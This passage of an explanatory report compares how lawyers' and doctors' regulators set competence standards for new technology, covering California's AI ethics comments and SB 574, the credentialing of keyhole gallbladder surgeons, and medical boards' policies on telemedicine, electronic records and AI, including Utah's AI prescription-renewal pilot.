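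Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Revises AI Ethics Proposals After Public Feedback* (2026) described the June version as broader on competence and more lenient on confidentiality. The June version covers what a lawyer enters into an AI tool as well as what the tool produces. But it requires less verification, the part that takes up a lawyer's time, than the March version did. Morris (2026), in *Supplemental COPRAC AI Public Comment*, a practitioner's response to the second consultation, called the June text a material improvement but still wanted verification in proportion to the risk, provisions on agents, and coordination with the bill then before the legislature.

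The change to the comment on client communication also reduced lawyers' obligations. In March, the comment required lawyers to inform the client once the use of AI crossed a threshold of risk or importance. In June, it dropped the threshold and required lawyers only to consider what the client needs to know. A lawyer who considers the question carefully and decides to say nothing has complied, and a client who later learns of the AI use would find it hard to show otherwise.

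As Mohebbi and Brewer explain, California's proposed amendments would change the comments to the rules but not the rules themselves, and under the state's Rule 1.0 a comment is no basis for discipline. LawSites therefore overstated the amendments' force when it expected them to make AI-specific obligations part of the enforceable rules and called California's approach "more muscular" than the ethics opinions of other states. The comments on citations matter more than the others because they point to duties that already bind lawyers, such as the statutory duty to use only truthful means.

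The court's request about agents led only to advice. Neither draft mentions agents, though LawSites argues that the wording on verification and supervision implicitly covers them. The State Bar of California says it addressed agents in revised practical guidance, which its board approved in May 2026. Under the guidance, lawyers must oversee a system more closely the more autonomy it has. They may not let an agent give legal advice, file pleadings or make substantive legal decisions without meaningful supervision and review. Competence also includes reassessing these systems from time to time, because providers keep updating them.

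The comments are unfinished. The State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page lists a further consultation on them, open until 12 January 2027. The bar's board must then consider them and the Supreme Court must adopt them, so the process the court started in August 2025 will take well over seventeen months.

### The legislature gets there first

Senate Bill 574, by Senator Thomas Umberg, covers much of the same ground. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) attributes the bill to a steady stream of cases in which lawyers and judges had relied carelessly on faulty AI output. The bill also codifies guidance from the Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state's courts, according to a Bloomberg Law report on the California State Senate's *In The News* page. Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026) reports votes of 40–0 in the Senate and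 75–0 in the Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026.

GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. A lawyer "shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence". Lawyers who use it as an aid must

- keep confidential, personally identifying and other nonpublic information out of any system that is not restricted to them and people they have authorized, who must have a duty to protect it;
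- take reasonable steps to verify the output, including all citations, and to correct errors in any material they use;
- disclose the use of generative AI to the court for all documents they submit, and consider disclosing it in material for the public.

A separate section of the California bill bars any court filing that contains a citation that no lawyer responsible for the filing has personally verified. A late amendment changed "the" responsible attorney to "an" attorney, so any one of the responsible lawyers can do the checking. Carolino (2026), in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use*, reports that the law firm Holland & Knight reads the section as covering citations from an associate, a research service or an old brief as well as those from a chatbot.

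The statute and the draft comments differ on verification and confidentiality. The June draft dropped the general duty to verify AI output. The statute restores it in a softer form, because "reasonable steps" leaves room for sampling. The lawyer with 30,000 emails is probably safe under both. The statute is stricter on confidentiality. Under the June draft, a lawyer considers the tool's security and data policies to judge whether the risk is substantial. Under the statute, a lawyer who enters an opposing party's home address into an open consumer chatbot breaks the law, however small the risk. Holland & Knight expects some publicly available tools to become unusable for legal work in California.

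The draft comments have no equivalent to the statute's duty of disclosure, and the scope of that duty is uncertain. California Courts Newsroom's *Use AI?* (2026) interprets it as applying when lawyers use generative AI to produce the documents they submit. But the statute refers to "the use of generative artificial intelligence" for all submitted documents, which could also cover a lawyer who asked a chatbot for ideas and then wrote every sentence alone. Courts will probably have to decide how much AI help requires disclosure.

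The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, eleven days before the bar's consultation closes, and the bar can still revise the comments to match it. If the court had adopted the June text first, California's comment on confidentiality would have been more permissive than the statute, and some lawyers would have relied on the comment.

### More advice, and the first attempts to cover agents

Other bar bodies have only issued advice. In July 2026 the Alabama State Bar released a formal opinion that encouraged lawyers to use AI and warned them to be open with clients about it to avoid inflating their bills, according to Law360's *Ala. State Bar Sets Guidance For Atty AI Use, Billing*. Alabama is one of the nine states that have never adopted the ABA's comment on technology, so its opinion shows that the general duties on competence and fees are enough to support advice on AI.

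The New York State Bar Association's guidelines of 31 October 2026 are the most detailed of these documents. The twenty guidelines come with commentary, including about nineteen pages on competence alone. Under the guidelines, lawyers should not bill for time that AI saved them or for time spent learning a new tool, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*. One guideline covers agents and other systems that have authority to act. The association's committee also recommended periodic updates, which is sensible because the guidelines are so closely tied to current products.

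Florida has gone furthest on agents. It has proposed a ban on letting them take depositions or negotiate claims, and Robert reports that lawyers should also tell clients when they are communicating with an AI program and when an agent is recording a conversation. The proposed opinion gives the example of an agent that manages a lawyer's calendar and assigns other agents to read emails, transcribe meetings and draft agendas, each with its own risks. Lawyers should also warn clients that the clients' own chats with an outside AI service may not be privileged, so an opponent could obtain them. In February 2026, a federal court in New York held in a criminal case, *United States v. Heppner*, that the defendant's chats with a public AI tool about the investigation were not privileged.

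California's guidance and Florida's proposal would treat some uses of AI agents differently. If an agent exchanges offers on an insurance claim while a lawyer reads and approves each one, that could well count as meaningful supervision in California. Under Florida's proposal, the lawyer should not use an agent to negotiate at all. A flat ban is easier to understand and apply, but it could become outdated if agents get better at routine negotiations. California's standard leaves lawyers unsure how much supervision is enough. A review committee of the Florida Bar's board is due to vote on the proposal in the week of 7 December 2026, and the final vote would probably follow in the spring.

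### No new model rule

The ABA does not appear to have amended its Model Rules to address AI, and its February 2026 change was on another subject. Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework* reports that a New York City Bar Association committee called in August 2026 for a national framework on AI in the Model Rules, which implies that none existed then. The ABA's main statement on AI is still Formal Opinion 512, which interprets the existing rules.

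In 2012 the ABA wrote a sentence about technology that most states adopted. State courts and legislatures have acted on AI without a common text, and the results differ. From January 2027, California lawyers who use AI to draft a brief will have to disclose it to the court. Rhode Island has advisory guidelines that call for lawyers to tell clients if they enter client information into an AI tool. Colorado has a comment that refers lawyers to ten other rules.

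## How did surgery set standards when keyhole operations arrived?

American surgeons began removing gallbladders through keyhole cuts in large numbers around the start of 1990. A surgical society issued advice within months, and in June 1992 New York State told its hospitals to require supervised cases. A national test of skill took almost twenty years to arrive. Researchers can count the injuries that result from incompetence with a surgical tool, so surgery provides better evidence than law about what a competence standard needed to contain.

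### A familiar operation on a screen

For about a century, surgeons removed gallbladders through a cut three to six inches long. Patients could spend a week in hospital and up to seven weeks recovering (Tang 2020, *Technological Change in "Ordinary Medicine"*). In the keyhole version, called laparoscopic cholecystectomy, the surgeon makes three or four half-inch cuts, inserts a camera and works with long instruments while watching a screen. Patients return to normal life within about a week.

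The surgeon has to judge depth from a flat, magnified picture and never touches the tissue by hand. Gibbs and Auerbach, in *Learning Curves for New Procedures*, consider the loss of touch the main reason the technique is hard to learn. The typical serious mistake is cutting the main bile duct, which drains the liver. To free the gallbladder, the surgeon is supposed to cut the short duct that connects it to the main one, but the two are easy to confuse from the camera's angle. A patient whose main duct has been cut may need several more operations.

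Experience with open surgery could make surgeons overconfident about the keyhole method. Jacques Périssat, a French pioneer of keyhole gallbladder removal, told Tang that some surgeons watched the operation once and thought they could do it the next day because they had already removed more than 3,000 gallbladders by open surgery.

### Learning it in a weekend

The German surgeon Erich Mühe performed the first reported keyhole gallbladder removal in September 1985, according to *A History of Cholecystectomy*. Few American surgeons took notice until April 1989, when Périssat showed a video at a trade booth during the meeting of the Society of American Gastrointestinal Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES). By early 1992, 81% of American general surgeons had adopted the operation, according to the survey *Diffusion of laparoscopic cholecystectomy among general surgeons in the United States* (1995).

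Patient demand drove much of the early spread of keyhole surgery. John Bagnato performed Mississippi's first keyhole gallbladder removal in December 1989, and three weeks later he told a reporter that people from across the state were staying in local motels while they waited for the operation. A surgeon in Ozark, Alabama, lost patients to a nearby town while he waited for a place on a course and for his instruments.

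The courses took one to three days. The medical director of one insurer described the training to the Los Angeles Times for *Danger on the Cutting Edge* (1992): "You operate on four pigs. If they live, you graduate." SAGES surgeons designed a three-day course in which trainees practised on pigs in teams of three, and each trainee operated once, assisted once and held the camera once. A private course in Nashville charged $3,000 for two days. The instrument maker U.S. Surgical helped set up a centre in Marietta, Georgia, that trained more than 1,300 doctors in the second half of 1990.

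Tang argues that what surgeons did after the course mattered more than the course itself. Some practised for weeks and assisted gynaecologists, who already used the camera, while others went straight to operating on patients. Tang cites a survey by Escarce, Shea and Schwartz of surgeons who took up the operation in 1989 or early 1990. Of these surgeons, 35% had never assisted at the operation before performing their first, and 58% performed their first without help from a more experienced colleague. They were the earliest adopters, and few experienced colleagues existed at the time, so the figures for later surgeons were probably better.

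### More duct injuries, fewer deaths

*A prospective analysis of 1518 laparoscopic cholecystectomies* (1991) pooled early keyhole gallbladder removals by members of the Southern Surgeons Club, who worked in both academic and private hospitals. The surgeons injured the bile duct in 0.5% of operations, compared with 0.1% to 0.2% in reports on open surgery. The injury rate was 2.2% in the first 13 operations by each surgical group and 0.1% afterwards. The study's percentages are based on only seven or eight injured patients.

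Larger counts gave a similar rate. Gibbs and Auerbach cite a survey of hospital surgery departments that found duct injuries in 0.6% of 77,604 operations. They suspect that the true rate was higher, because the departments were reporting on themselves. Bernard and Hartman (1993), in *Complications After Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, gave a much more alarming estimate from New York State's records, that serious injuries might be about 15 times as common as in open surgery. Their estimate is weaker evidence than the pooled cases because it includes injuries to major blood vessels as well as ducts and depends on hospitals' incident reports.

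Yet the operation was also saving lives. In Maryland, the death rate for gallbladder removal fell from 0.84% in 1989 to 0.56% in 1992, according to The Gray Sheet's *Cholecystectomy Mortality Rate in Maryland Drops 33%*. But doctors were removing more gallbladders, 21% more in New York, so a lower risk per operation did not necessarily mean that fewer people were harmed. Any standard had to protect patients from inexperienced surgeons while still giving them access to a method that was better when experienced surgeons used it.

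### What a learning curve implies for a minimum

A learning curve describes how errors fall as someone repeats a task. Moore and Bennett (1995), in *The learning curve for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, measured it for 55 members of the Southern Surgeons Club who had performed 8,839 keyhole gallbladder removals. Thirteen of the surgeons had caused 15 bile duct injuries between them. In their statistical model, only the surgeon's experience with the operation had a significant effect. The estimated risk of a duct injury was 1.7% in a surgeon's first case and 0.17% in the fiftieth, and 90% of the injuries happened within a surgeon's first 30 cases.

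Moore and Bennett suggested that hospitals might wait until surgeons were past the early part of the learning curve before granting privileges. But the curve has no natural point at which a surgeon becomes competent. If a rule required ten supervised operations, the surgeon would first operate alone on the eleventh. The risk in that operation would be about 1.1% if risk falls by the same proportion with each case, or nearer 0.4% if most of the fall comes early, as in a power law. Both figures are well below the 1.7% risk in the first operation and well above the 0.17% risk in the fiftieth, so ten would be a compromise, as would any other number.

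A higher minimum also requires more supervision. Under a fifty-case rule, someone experienced has to be in the room for each of a surgeon's first fifty operations, so a rural surgeon who removes 25 gallbladders a year would need a supervisor for two years. In 1990 most towns had nobody who could supervise them.

Supervision seems to work. Gibbs and Auerbach describe a Japanese comparison of eight surgeons who trained with ten supervised operations and eight who had only two observed sessions. Over the next 21 months, major complications occurred in 0.5% of the first group's operations and 2% of the second's. The evidence is modest, since there were only sixteen surgeons and they reported their own results, but the comparison was a direct test of the rule.

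Each procedure also needs its own minimum number of cases. Gibbs and Auerbach put the threshold for proficiency at about 15 to 20 cases for keyhole gallbladder removal and 25 to 30 for a keyhole operation against acid reflux, even though most surgeons who took up the reflux operation already had basic keyhole skills.

### Fifteen supervised cases in New York

In 1990 Cuschieri, Berci and McSherry argued in a journal editorial that only specialised centres should offer keyhole gallbladder removal until researchers had refined it. No American surgical body had the power to impose this. In May 1990 the Society of American Gastrointestinal Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES) took a less restrictive approach and published criteria for hospitals to use when deciding which surgeons could perform keyhole operations. Surgeons should already have permission to use the camera for diagnosis, train with an expert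 or on a hands-on course, and watch one operation. SAGES added that having an expert observe the surgeon's own first cases "may be desirable".

*Laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (1991) reports that 35 of the 40 doctors on an American Medical Association panel stressed that surgeons should at first operate on patients only under expert supervision.

Hospitals still decided who could perform the operation, and they had reasons to be lenient. The Los Angeles Times reported that the committees granting privileges often included the surgeons who wanted to do the operation, or their close colleagues, and that a hospital that refused could lose patients to another across town. From the start, Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles required surgeons to take a recognised course, practise on animals and operate under supervision, but many hospitals had no specific rules. One New York hospital set its qualifications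 for the operation five months after a surgeon injured a patient's bowel.

Between autumn 1990 and March 1992, New York's hospitals reported 128 incidents involving the operation, including six deaths. On 12 June 1992 the state's health department, which oversees hospitals, issued a memorandum on granting surgeons privileges to perform it. Hospitals were first to check that a surgeon had assisted at five or more operations and then performed at least ten under the supervision of a surgeon who already held the privilege. Hulka and Levy, in *Teaching and credentialing*, believe this was the first time an American state had imposed training guidelines on surgery.

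New York could act because it collected injury reports. California and other states had no comparable reports, according to the Los Angeles Times, and without them a health department would have had little evidence except lawsuits and rumour.

Accounts differ on how binding the memorandum was. Tang describes it as a state mandate. Bernard and Hartman write that it advised closer attention to training and reminded hospital boards of duties they already had. Either way, it was addressed to hospitals, so a surgeon who ignored it risked losing a privilege at one hospital, not a licence.

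SAGES's president, Frederick Greene, called the state's move a "wake-up call" and warned that governments would take over if surgeons did not regulate themselves. In October 1992 the society approved stricter advice, published as *Guidelines for granting of privileges for laparoscopic (peritoneoscopic) general surgery* (1993). Under these guidelines, surgeons had to assist at the operation and then work under an experienced observer until the observer certified their proficiency in writing. But SAGES set no minimum number of operations, and recommended assessing proficiency "regardless of the number of procedures performed".

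A hospital clerk can check New York's count, but a clumsy surgeon passes after ten cases just as a gifted one does. SAGES's approach could hold the clumsy surgeon back if the observer is willing to fail a colleague. The society recognized this risk and recommended that observers be unbiased and answer to the hospital's committee. Gibbs and Auerbach judged that such guidelines were based more on common sense and clinical experience than on rigorous evidence, and that nobody knew how much they influenced hospitals.

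### A test of skill

A third approach was to measure skill directly. SAGES asked the surgeons Lee Swanstrom and Nathaniel Soper to lead the work, and they brought in Gerald Fried to design the practical part, according to the American College of Surgeons' *Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery* (2014). The resulting program, known as FLS, combines a course with an examination. Candidates answer questions on basic knowledge and surgical decisions, then complete five timed tasks inside a training box, such as moving pegs, cutting out a marked circle and tying knots.

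The first candidates took the examination in October 2004. By July 2009, 2,189 people had taken it, according to *Trends and results of the first five years*. It became compulsory for surgeons in training in the 2009–2010 academic year, when the American Board of Surgery began requiring them to pass it before taking the first of its own certifying examinations (American College of Surgeons, 2012).

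The test sets a minimum standard. Its designers aimed for a 90% pass rate, and 88% of candidates passed, according to *Trends and results of the first 5 years* (2011). Fried's group at McGill University found that people who scored well on the box tasks also received higher ratings from observers in real operations. This supports the test, but its designers did the research, and the ratings measured technique rather than patient outcomes. In *Two-year skill retention and certification exam performance*, Mashaud, Castellvi and colleagues (2010) trained 91 residents (surgeons in training) on the five tasks. They measured how much skill the residents retained after two years and how many passed the examination, so the study also provides little evidence about patients.

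Surgeons still cause major bile duct injuries in 0.3% to 0.5% of keyhole gallbladder removals, a rate that has barely changed despite better training, according to *Patient and surgeon predictors of achieving the critical view of safety*. Most of these injuries happen when a surgeon misreads the anatomy, which moving pegs quickly does not test. The persistent injury rate also casts some doubt on the learning-curve study. If fifty cases reliably brought the risk down to 0.17%, the national rate should have fallen much further, because new surgeons typically finished their training with more than fifty of these operations by about 2000. Perhaps the club's surgeons were better than average.

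The test is also poorly suited to a new technology because surgeons who are already certified don't have to take it. This exempted those who learned the operation at weekend courses in 1990. Gynaecologists had made a similar choice earlier. Many were using the camera for sterilisations by the mid-1970s, and from 1982 their board required training programmes to vouch for each new candidate's skill with it. Hulka and Levy note that no medical organisation had by then dealt with doctors who learned the method after their training. SAGES and the American College of Surgeons have tried to close this gap by recommending that hospitals require FLS for keyhole privileges, but each hospital can decline.

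### Robots, and hospitals deciding again

In robotic surgery, the surgeon sits at a console away from the patient and controls mechanical arms that hold the instruments. Robotic gallbladder removals among older Americans on Medicare rose 37-fold between 2010 and 2019, according to *Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*. Patients who had them were more likely to need treatment for a bile duct injury than those who had ordinary keyhole surgery, although overall complication rates were similar. Critics reply that the surgeons were still learning, as Sheetz, Thumma and colleagues (2024) report in *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy*. If the critics are right, the case for more supervision at the start is stronger.

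No national requirement exists for robotic surgery. Harris, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Training and credentialing in robotic general surgery*, found no universally accepted standard, wide differences between institutions and heavy reliance on certificates from the companies that sell the robots. They propose simulator training and scored assessments that would apply to any manufacturer's robot. According to *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a society of robotic urologists recommends three to five supervised cases before independent practice, at most a third of New York's number from 1992. This looks low, because the same review puts the learning curve for some robotic procedures at 12 to 15 cases, even for surgeons with keyhole experience, simulator practice and structured supervision.

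Hospitals differ in the type of requirement they set as well as in the number of cases. Deaconess Hospital requires 20 robotic operations in two years to renew a surgeon's robotic privileges. A surgeon who has done fewer must pass a supervised case, and one who has done fewer than three must start the process again. At Stony Brook Medicine, a supervisor rates new robotic surgeons once they reach the minimum number of cases, and those who score below 3 in any category may not yet operate alone. The difference between the hospitals largely follows the earlier disagreement between New York and SAGES.

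According to Fox (2025), in *Special Session Focuses on Credentialing and Privileging in Robotic Surgery*, the surgeon Alisa Coker drafted a robotic surgery policy at Johns Hopkins, but the hospital's leaders rejected it as bureaucracy. The hospital adopted the policy a few years later, after its malpractice insurer refused to cover robotic cases without one. Lawyers for injured patients had begun to ask about surgeons' training. Health insurers had told the Los Angeles Times in 1992 that supervising doctors was not their job, but malpractice insurers have a stronger motive to do it because they pay when an untrained surgeon injures someone.

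### Dates for the three lags

January 1990 is a reasonable arrival date for keyhole gallbladder surgery. Surgeons in Mississippi and Wisconsin did the first such operations in their states in December 1989, and hospitals in many other towns followed within months.

| Event | Date | Time since January 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| First guidance, from SAGES | May 1990 | 4 months |
| New York's supervised-case requirement | 12 June 1992 | 2 years 5 months |
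| National board's skills test, for new surgeons only | 2009–2010 academic year | About 19½ years |
| First sanction by a licensing authority | Not established | Unknown |

Guidance came four months after keyhole surgery arrived, or with no lag if arrival is dated to the summer of 1990. The lag before a binding rule depends on whether New York's memorandum counts as binding. If it does, the lag is about two and a half years, but only for New York. If it was advice, the first binding requirement on surgeons nationally is the 2009 test, which a surgeon can still avoid by practising without a board certificate.

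The discipline lag cannot be dated reliably. Patients sued long before any national requirement existed. *Malpractice litigation involving laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (1997) covers 44 suits over operations performed between February 1989 and June 1992. One California patient's lawyer said the surgeon had not told the patient that the operation was his first. But a verdict against a surgeon only makes the surgeon or an insurer pay, and does not change the surgeon's licence.

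## How have medical boards dealt with telemedicine, electronic records and AI?

State medical boards usually respond to a new technology by telling doctors that their existing duties still apply. The Federation of State Medical Boards took this approach in its model policies on telemedicine in 2014 and AI in 2024. Massachusetts went further with electronic records by making proficiency in them a condition of a medical licence. AI tools that act without a doctor pose a new problem, because boards set competence standards only for the people they license. In Utah, software began renewing prescriptions before the medical board had heard of the plan.

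### Telemedicine

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) published its first guidelines on practising medicine over the internet in 2002, when websites were selling prescription drugs to people who had only filled in a questionnaire. In April 2014, its delegates replaced them with a model policy on telemedicine, the treatment of patients at a distance, usually by video. Under the policy, doctors needed a licence in the state where the patient was. They could take on new patients without meeting them in person, but a questionnaire alone was not enough to justify a prescription.

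The central standard was that remote care had to be as good as care in person. AJMC, a journal on managed care, reported that doctors "will be required" to meet it, but the document was only advisory. The drafters acknowledged that it was hard to adapt rules "historically intended for the in-person provision" of medicine. Their solution did not require doctors to learn anything specific about the technology.

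The licensing requirement was already enforceable under state law. In 2009, a California court sentenced Christian Hageseth, a Colorado doctor, to nine months in jail for practising without a California licence. He had prescribed an antidepressant over the internet to a student he had never met.

States were free to reject the rest of the policy, and Texas did. In 2015, its medical board adopted a rule requiring a face-to-face meeting before a doctor prescribed to a new patient, a year after FSMB accepted doctor-patient relationships that began by video. Teladoc, a company that sells remote consultations, sued on antitrust grounds, and a federal judge blocked the rule. The legislature ended the dispute in 2017 with a law that let doctors take on new patients remotely.

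During the pandemic, from March 2020, nearly every state waived some of its licensing requirements for out-of-state doctors. The states acted within weeks, after FSMB had spent years trying to coordinate such changes. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, also began paying for remote visits to patients at home. The federal health department counted about 840,000 remote Medicare visits in 2019 and 52.7 million in 2020.

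But the waivers changed where doctors could practise, not the standard of care. Most lapsed as the emergency ended, though some states kept part of the change. Arizona, for example, passed a law in 2021 that lets out-of-state doctors register to treat patients there remotely. FSMB's revised model policy of 2022 still holds telemedicine to the same standard as in-person care, but allows more exceptions to the licensing requirement, such as follow-up care for a patient who is travelling.

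If telemedicine entered ordinary practice in 2020, FSMB's 2014 guidance came six years earlier, a negative guidance lag. An earlier date for telemedicine's arrival is also defensible, since companies were selling remote consultations nationally well before 2014. Either way, the boards already had a general standard when millions of patients suddenly needed remote care, and did not have to write one in an emergency.

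### Massachusetts puts electronic records into the licence

On 6 August 2012, Massachusetts enacted Chapter 224, a law on health costs. It directed the state's medical board to require applicants for a licence to demonstrate proficiency in electronic health records, electronic prescribing and ordering tests and drugs by computer. At a minimum, applicants needed the skills to comply with "meaningful use", the federal standard for doctors who wanted subsidies for adopting electronic records.

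The legislature had turned a federal payment standard into a competence standard, which caused trouble because the federal scheme was open only to certain doctors who treated enough patients on public insurance. A psychiatrist in private practice who took no insurance could be an expert user of electronic records and still be unable to qualify. The state's medical society warned that thousands of doctors could lose their licences under a strict reading.

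The board softened the requirement in the regulation that took effect in January 2015. Doctors could comply in any of four ways:

- take part in the federal scheme;
- work at, or hold privileges at, a hospital that took part;
- use the state's network for exchanging health records;
- complete three hours of accredited courses on electronic records.

Doctors had to meet the requirement only once, and the board exempted some groups, including doctors in training. A surgeon with privileges at a large Boston hospital met it without showing that she could use the hospital's software, and a doctor outside the hospital system could meet it in an afternoon.

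The Massachusetts rule was binding, and the board could enforce it by refusing a licence or a renewal. But it required only affiliation or attendance, and researchers do not appear to have tested whether it made doctors better at using electronic records. It also arrived late, since federal surveys found that about half of office-based doctors used some form of electronic record by 2010 and more than four in five by 2014. Federal subsidies probably did far more than the licence requirement to spread the records.

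The law also became outdated quickly because it named a technology. The federal government dropped the name "meaningful use" from its programme in 2018, three years after the requirement took effect. A state that required proficiency in a particular kind of AI for a licence would face the same problem, probably sooner.

### FSMB's policy on AI

The FSMB began considering AI in November 2019, when it co-hosted a symposium with a law firm. A later task force concluded that boards should treat AI as a tool of medical practice, and that the first guidance should cover the ethical duties of doctors who choose to use it. FSMB delegates adopted a policy along those lines in April 2024, 17 months after ChatGPT's release.

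| Date | Measure | Legal force | Months after ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | FSMB's AI policy | Model policy | 17 |
| 8 November 2024 | New Mexico's first AI policy | Board policy | 23 |
| 21 August 2025 | New Mexico's revision, with sanctions | Board policy that relies on a statute | 33 |
| December 2026 | FSMB's recommendations on autonomous AI | None until a state board adopts them | 48 |
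| April 2027 (due) | Workgroup's report to FSMB's delegates | Model policy, if they adopt it | 53 |

The lag would be longer if measured from April 2018, when the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared IDx-DR, which looks for eye disease in people with diabetes and was the first AI system allowed to make a diagnosis on its own. But most doctors had no such tool in 2018. *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (Sherman, 2026) cites a national survey in which 81% of doctors reported using AI in 2026, more than double the share in 2023. AI therefore probably became part of ordinary practice around 2023, and by that measure FSMB was fairly quick.

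Under FSMB's policy, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), the doctor is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should answer for harm that results, because boards regulate doctors and have no direct authority over tools. Scrutiny should increase as a tool comes closer to practising medicine, so a board would worry more about a program that recommends chemotherapy than one that books appointments.

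Under the policy, a doctor who fails to apply human judgement to an AI output also violates their professional duties. A doctor who follows a recommendation without being able to give a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. If the software is too complex for anyone to trace how it produced a recommendation, the doctor should still offer a reasonable interpretation of how it did so and explain why acting on the recommendation was sound.

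The policy is more awkward when the doctor disagrees with the software. Under it, she should record why, and her reason should generally be that following the advice would not have met the standard of care. But medicine often offers more than one acceptable treatment. Suppose a program recommends one common blood-pressure drug and the doctor prefers another that is equally good. Her choice is sound, but she can't honestly claim that the program's was substandard. Read literally, the policy favours the software's suggestion over her own judgement, which is surely unintended.

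State boards based 6% of their disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019 on inadequate record-keeping. Many doctors now let AI draft their notes, but they remain responsible for reviewing the drafts. FSMB also wants doctors to tell patients when and how they use AI, and to get consent before using it in a patient's care.

The policy is weaker on education. FSMB's press release (2024) said the policy recommended requiring continuing education on AI, but the text only encourages doctors to "regularly engage" in accredited courses and does not ask boards to make attendance a condition of license renewal. The policy warns against underuse of AI as well as overuse, since a doctor who ignores AI may miss tools that would help patients. Until then, bar regulators had been more cautious about suggesting that avoiding AI could be a failing.

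Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association, objected that the policy created a new duty and made the doctor "solely liable" for harm, according to Law360. He wanted responsibility to fall on whoever was best placed to prevent the harm. The policy does not use the word "solely", and under it, hospitals should give doctors performance reports on the tools they select. But a medical board can't suspend a software company, so its sanctions would fall on the doctor. Courts and legislatures would have to divide the financial liability.

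### What state boards did with the policy

State boards have been slow to turn the policy into standards. In August 2026 Sherman, an FSMB lawyer giving personal views, reported on a review of public minutes from 63 medical and osteopathic boards. Only 24 had put AI on an agenda since 2023, and most of those were still learning about the subject. West Virginia had set up a committee. North Dakota had bought an AI tool to help with its own investigations, which does not change the standard for doctors.

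The New Mexico Medical Board acted early with its *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2024), which was about a page long and borrowed several sentences from the FSMB. It expected doctors to have enough basic AI literacy to explain a tool's capabilities and limits, judge the quality of its output and guard against bias. It also expected them to know about a tool's design and training data, but it listed no sanctions.

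The board rewrote the document in August 2025. New Mexico Medical Board's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Medical Practice* (2024), which keeps the original issue date, lists the possible consequences of a violation:

- letters of concern or reprimand;
- fines;
- mandatory retraining;
- suspension or revocation of the licence.

The policy's force comes from the state's Medical Practice Act, although the list makes it look like a binding rule. Under the revised policy, a failure to understand or oversee AI properly "could constitute" unprofessional conduct under that act. The board would still have to prove the statutory offence, as it could have before it had an AI policy. The policy mainly makes it harder for a doctor to plead ignorance.

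The board added sanctions but reduced what doctors have to know. The revised policy asks for "a basic understanding of AI technologies" and awareness of their limits and biases, but no longer expects doctors to know a tool's design and training data. Courses on AI are only "strongly encouraged". The criteria for acceptable tools are also loose. A tool has to meet only one of three, and a company can satisfy one of them without FDA clearance by disclosing the tool's purpose, limits, training data and known biases. Tools without clearance must still meet the ordinary standard of care.

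Lowering the knowledge requirement may have been wise. In September 2024, the Washington State Medical Association objected to a similar proposal from the state's medical commission because doctors would have to understand information about algorithms that companies may keep secret (WSMA, 2024). A family doctor can learn that a tool performs poorly on children, but she usually can't find out what data its developers used, and the board can't fairly enforce a duty she has no way to meet.

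The Washington Medical Commission put the AI proposal on the same agenda as a review of its telemedicine policy. By August 2026, according to Sherman, it was drafting a policy to affirm that only humans can hold a medical licence. The dispute in 2024 had been about how much doctors should know about software, but by 2026 the commission was also considering whether software could replace them.

### Utah lets software renew prescriptions

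Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can agree to relax how a rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period, an arrangement often called a regulatory sandbox. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the head of the agency that regulates the industry must also sign the agreement.

The first medical agreement went to Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced it on 6 January as the country's first state-approved programme to let an AI system legally take part in prescription renewal decisions. Patients can get 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of drugs that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill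 pilot program in Utah* reports that the programme covers 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control. Each renewal costs the patient $4.

Doctors' supervision of Utah's AI prescription program decreases in stages. At first, a doctor reviews every decision before it reaches the pharmacy, and in the second stage doctors review decisions afterwards, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, the system can prescribe by itself in a class of drugs once a doctor has checked its first 250 renewals in that class, and reviewers then sample about 10% of prescriptions.

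On 20 April, 11 of the Utah Medical Licensing Board's 14 members signed a letter complaining that the board had learned of the agreement only after the state had made it (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They wanted people with medical training to review such proposals in advance, and they called on the state to "immediately suspend" the pilot, as Axios reported in *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026).

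The state replied to the board's complaint the next day and kept the pilot running. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) came jointly from the AI office and the Division of Professional Licensing, whose letterhead the board had used. The division was a party to the agreement. The safeguard requiring a licensing agency to approve each pilot had therefore worked as designed, but it gave the doctors on the medical board no say. Alan Smith, the board's chair, speaking personally, summed up the state's message in The Next Web's *Utah let an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor*: "Yes this is going on. And no, you don't have a say in it". The five members of the panel overseeing the pilot were all AI specialists, and none were doctors.

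Supporters of the pilots have a serious case, because patients who run out of a medicine often stop taking it. In another pilot, Legion Health uses AI to renew psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce defended that pilot on the grounds that up to 500,000 residents, by its estimate, lack adequate access to mental health care. Medical Economics (2026) reported in May that Doctronic's initial results suggested the programme was working. But doctors were still reviewing every renewal at that stage, so those results are weak evidence about how safe the system will be without that review.

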